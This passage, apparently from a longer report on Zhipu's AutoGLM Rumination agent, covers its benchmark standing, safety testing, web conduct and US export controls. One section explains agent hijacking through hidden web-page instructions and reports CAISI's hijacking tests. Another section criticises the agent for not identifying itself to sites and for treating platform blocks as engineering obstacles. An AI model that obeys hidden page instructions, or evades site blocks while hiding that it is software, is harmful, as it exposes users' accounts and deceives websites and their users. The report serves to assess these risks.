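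GLM-4.5, Zhipu's best general model in the summer of 2025, found about half as many of these answers as OpenAI's Deep Research had found in the spring. GLM-Z1-Rumination was specially trained to search and could in principle have done better than GLM-4.5, its successor. But GLM-4.5 had eleven times as many parameters in total and had also been trained to browse. If GLM-Z1-Rumination had beaten Deep Research on a test like this, Zhipu would have had good reason to publish the score.

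The gap has narrowed since. In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu compared its next flagship with American models on eight tests, including BrowseComp, and judged it comparable on average to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. *DRBench Pro* (November 2026) collects results from other research benchmarks. In one of them, GLM-5.2 was nearly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on two of three measures (0.68 against 0.67, and 0.69 against 0.70) and behind on the other (0.80 against 0.86).

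The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag in general ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall capabilities close to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI tested mathematics, science, programming and cybersecurity, but not web research. This later evidence does not support the claims of March 2025, but it does show that Zhipu became a serious competitor.

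### Safety testing

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them as if they came from the user. This is called *agent hijacking*. A chatbot that follows such instructions may give a bad answer, but an agent with a browser logged in to its user's accounts may also send a message or give away private information.

Zhipu does not appear to have published any test of AutoGLM Rumination for this or other risks, though it may have run tests privately. The closest thing to an outside review is the AutoGLM entry in the MIT AI Agent Index, which mainly concerns AutoGLM 2.0. Its compilers found no risk evaluations in the 2024 AutoGLM paper or two later technical papers. They also found no outside testing, documented safety measures or programme for reporting vulnerabilities. They found no known incidents either, but that is only weak reassurance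 given so little outside scrutiny.

Users of AutoGLM 2.0 could pause or stop the agent at any time, and had to handle certain steps themselves, such as logging in, paying or deciding whether to publish a blog post. The agent ran on a cloud computer, which limited the damage it could do to the user's own machine. The 2025 preview worked in the user's browser, so it lacked this separation. The Taiwanese testers' hotel booking stopped at the payment page, so the preview left at least some payments to people.

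Zhipu published a safety result for GLM-4.5, one of the models behind AutoGLM 2.0. On SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as privacy, illegal activities and mental health, GLM-4.5 scored 89.9%, about the same as GPT-4.1. Its lowest score was 77.4%, on unfairness and bias. The test checks whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list, so a model could do well on it and still obey a malicious instruction on a web page.

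CAISI ran a more relevant test on GLM-5.2. It placed the model in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, some of which contained hijacking attacks. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai had reported no results of its own on agent security. GLM-5.2 is more than a year newer than AutoGLM Rumination, so its good result doesn't show that the earlier agent was secure.

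### Conduct towards websites

The Index also reports that AutoGLM operated web pages as a person would and did not identify itself as software in its requests to sites. It found no published policy on web conduct, such as whether the agent follows the instructions that many sites post for automated visitors. Zhipu says it labels AI-generated content, as Chinese rules have required since September 2025, but the Index found nothing about telling other people that they are dealing with an agent.

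Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has treated being blocked by platforms as an engineering problem. This is partly reasonable, since some blocks are accidental, such as when a site misclassifies fast reading as an attack, and a user who may read a page could reasonably ask software to read it for them. But many platforms block automated visitors on purpose, to protect their servers, their users' data or their business. Better engineering can get an agent past these blocks, but it does not give the agent permission to use the site.

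The agent has the strongest reason to identify itself when it publishes something. A Xiaohongshu user may care whether a person runs an account they follow, and the platform cannot enforce rules about automated accounts if it cannot recognise them. If Zhipu's agent identified itself, some sites would block it, making it less useful for the very sources Zhipu advertised. That would hurt Zhipu and its users, but an agent that stays unidentified mostly harms websites and the people who use them.

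## What did the US Entity List restrict, and what did it leave open?

On 16 January 2025, ten weeks before Zhipu launched AutoGLM Rumination, the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List. The listing restricts what others may supply to Zhipu. It does not ban people from using Zhipu's products or downloading its models, so it did not stop people abroad from trying the free agent. Its effect on Zhipu is harder to measure, partly because older rules had already cut the company off from the best American chips.

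### The rule and its stated grounds

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the list. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, added ten Zhipu companies: the parent, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and nine subsidiaries. One of them, Beijing Zhipu Qingyan Technology, shares its name with the chatbot that later gained the Rumination feature.

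Suppliers need a licence to send these companies any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exports of commercial goods, software and technology. The EAR cover ordinary products as well as advanced chips. BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refuses them.

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who is on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep Zhipu on the list.

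In the notice, BIS explains the listing of the ten companies in one sentence, saying that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It names no military customer, contract or project. BIS was more specific about the only other company added by the notice, which it said was co-developing lithography technology for advanced chip factories in China.

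A listing legally requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". BIS may have such facts about Zhipu in files it cannot publish, but outsiders cannot check them. The department's announcement, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (BIS, 2025), repeats the accusation without adding evidence. In it, Alan Estevez, then in charge of export controls, describes the additions as a message that supporting China's military modernisation has consequences.

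### What it means for users and developers

The extra licence requirement applies when a listed company is a party to an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a country. In practice, it applies when Zhipu is the buyer, recipient or end user. When someone downloads a Zhipu model, Zhipu is instead the supplier.

The EAR also generally exclude published software and technology that anyone can obtain. A developer in California who posts an improvement to the open-source GLM-Z1-Rumination on a public website is publishing it, even if Zhipu's engineers then download it. Emailing them unpublished code is riskier, because that could count as an export to a listed company.

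| Activity | Likely position under the Entity List |
|---|---|
| Asking the hosted agent an ordinary question | No licence needed |
| Downloading the published weights | No licence needed |
| Running the weights on one's own servers for customers | No licence needed, if nothing controlled goes to Zhipu |
| Posting an improvement where anyone can get it | Generally outside the EAR |
| Uploading unpublished technical files to the hosted agent | May need a licence, if the files contain US-controlled technology |
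| Sending Zhipu private code or engineering help | May need a licence |
| Selling Zhipu a server with American chips | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse it |

File uploads are the case an ordinary user could most easily overlook. An engineer who asks the agent to summarise confidential design documents sends them to Zhipu's servers. Running the downloadable model on a private machine avoids this, although search queries still go to whichever search engine the engineer has connected.

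The listing is also not a financial sanction, so it does not freeze Zhipu's assets or stop customers from paying the company. Other laws or an employer's rules may still restrict the use of Chinese AI services.

The United States briefly planned to control some AI models themselves. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also issued in January 2025, added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. It did not cover published weights such as Zhipu's. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, and it formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

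Zhipu's entry in the published rule has no "Footnote 4" designation, which would have extended the licence requirement to more foreign-made products. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* incorrectly reports that the company received one. Even without the footnote, the EAR can cover a foreign-made product if it contains enough controlled American content or comes directly from certain American technology.

### The earlier chip controls

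BIS began restricting China's access to advanced computing chips in October 2022, more than two years before it listed Zhipu. Those controls depend on the chip and its destination, so they apply to Chinese companies whether or not they are on the Entity List. Bloomberg (2025) noted when BIS announced the listing that the chip controls already limited Zhipu's access to the most advanced AI hardware. The listing added restrictions specific to Zhipu that also cover much less sensitive products.

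The difference became more important in January 2026, when BIS relaxed the general controls. It began reviewing exports to China of Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones case by case, instead of with a presumption of denial. Chinese companies that were not on the Entity List now had a chance of being allowed to buy the H200.

Zhipu gained little from this. The conditions in the Federal Register exclude any sale that the controls on particular users prohibit. They also require buyers to screen their customers and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, such as companies restricted under the part of the EAR that contains the Entity List. A Chinese cloud company that bought H200s under the new policy was therefore not supposed to rent them to Zhipu.

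### Zhipu's reply and its later disclosures

Zhipu responded on the day of the announcement. In the statement that Geopolitechs reproduces, Zhipu strongly opposed the decision, called it factually baseless and said the decision would not materially affect its business because it had "end-to-end core large-model technologies".

That argument is weak on its own, because a company that owns a model's design still needs chips to train it. Zhipu made a more careful case in the December 2025 prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale. It acknowledged that being on the Entity List restricted its ability to obtain goods, software and technology. But it said that it had not relied on items subject to the EAR between the start of 2022 and June 2025, and that the restrictions had therefore caused no material harm. Its sanctions lawyers agreed.

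The company's accounts are consistent with the claim about sales. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was 190.9 million yuan, more than four times the 44.9 million of a year earlier. Revenue from systems installed for customers in Malaysia and Singapore also rose, from 1.1 million yuan in the whole of 2024 to 17.9 million in those six months. Zhipu also earned less than 0.9 million yuan from a group of other markets that included the United States.

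These figures are good evidence that the listing did not drive customers away, but they don't show whether it limited Zhipu's computing power, since a company can sell more while training its models more slowly than it would like. Zhipu's net loss nearly doubled over the same period, to 2.36 billion yuan. The company said a main reason was its growing spending on research, including computing services from outside suppliers. The accounts do not show how much of that spending, if any, resulted from the listing.

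Renting chips may explain how Zhipu could say that it did not rely on controlled items. A company that rents time on a chip never takes delivery of it, and the export rules mainly covered deliveries. Zhipu warned investors that the rules could change, since American politicians were calling for controls on cloud computing. Its directors expected the listing to do no material harm in the near future, but they assumed that the United States would not widen the restrictions.

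The listing had one definite drawback for Zhipu, which had to exclude American investors from its share offering. Because the company was on the Entity List, a separate US rule on investment in Chinese technology barred Americans, with a few exceptions, from buying its shares before they were publicly traded. The offering could still go ahead, and Americans could buy the shares once trading began.

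### City funding and the free release

Zhipu had other sources of money. In March 2025, the month of the launch, it secured funding from state-backed investors in three Chinese cities. Press reports at the time put the amounts at more than 1 billion yuan from Hangzhou, 500 million from Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu. The total, at least 1.8 billion yuan, was nearly six times Zhipu's 2024 revenue. At the company's average spending rate for the first half of 2025, about 327 million yuan a month, the money would have lasted five and a half months.

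The cities probably wanted local business in return, as Chinese cities often do when they invest in technology companies. Zhipu had set up subsidiaries in Zhuhai and Chengdu in December 2024, and another in Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, in February 2025. The investments helped keep Zhipu running despite heavy losses, and so indirectly helped pay for the free agent. There is no evidence that any of the cities asked for the agent to be free or set money aside for it.

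Competition is a more plausible explanation for the free release than the Entity List, though the timing fits both. Zhipu was releasing open models well before it was listed. It published the weights of GLM-130B in 2022, and by the time of the listing it had more than 50 open models with over 30 million downloads between them, according to Zhang (2025), in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology outlet, links the company's stronger emphasis on open source in 2025 to competition from DeepSeek, which had recently released DeepSeek-R1, and other rivals.

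### The November 2026 rule on overseas computing

Zhipu was still on the Entity List at the end of April 2026, and there is no sign that the committee has removed it since. Its new English name doesn't affect the listing, because the listing applies to the company itself.

In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would include Zhipu's newer, wholly owned subsidiaries in Zhuhai and Chengdu. It then suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has prolonged the suspension, those subsidiaries now face the same licence requirement as their parent.

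A larger change followed ten days later, on 19 November 2026, when a new rule restricted Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries to use advanced American chips without importing them. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they risk restrictions on future supplies.

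The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

That is enough to train a model the size of GLM-Z1-Rumination. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Zhipu's 32-billion-parameter base model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have needed about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s could do that in a little under four months. But the limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so Zhipu might have to share it, and Zhipu's models have since become much larger.

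The new rule depends on where a company is headquartered, so it would still apply to Zhipu if BIS removed the company from the Entity List.

### The delay to GLM-5.5

The first reported effects were on GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next flagship model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, Zhipu planned to release the model in November 2026, missed that date, and then hoped to finish by the end of the year. One person familiar with the matter said the new computing restrictions could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

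The rule is unlikely to explain the original delay, because it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing services another 90 days. The same person said the delay was partly because American companies had become better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to stop rivals from distilling their models.

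If that account is right, Zhipu had been counting on other companies' models to help train its own, which would seem inconsistent with its 2025 statement that it had all the core technology itself. But the account comes from one anonymous person, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The missed date is better supported, since two people confirmed it.

If losing access to foreign data centres could delay Zhipu's most important model by months, the company depends on American chips more than its statement to investors about controlled items suggested. It may have come to depend on them only after June 2025, when the period covered by that statement ended. Zhipu is also trying to get more out of smaller models, and says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, can match models with 2 to 3 trillion.
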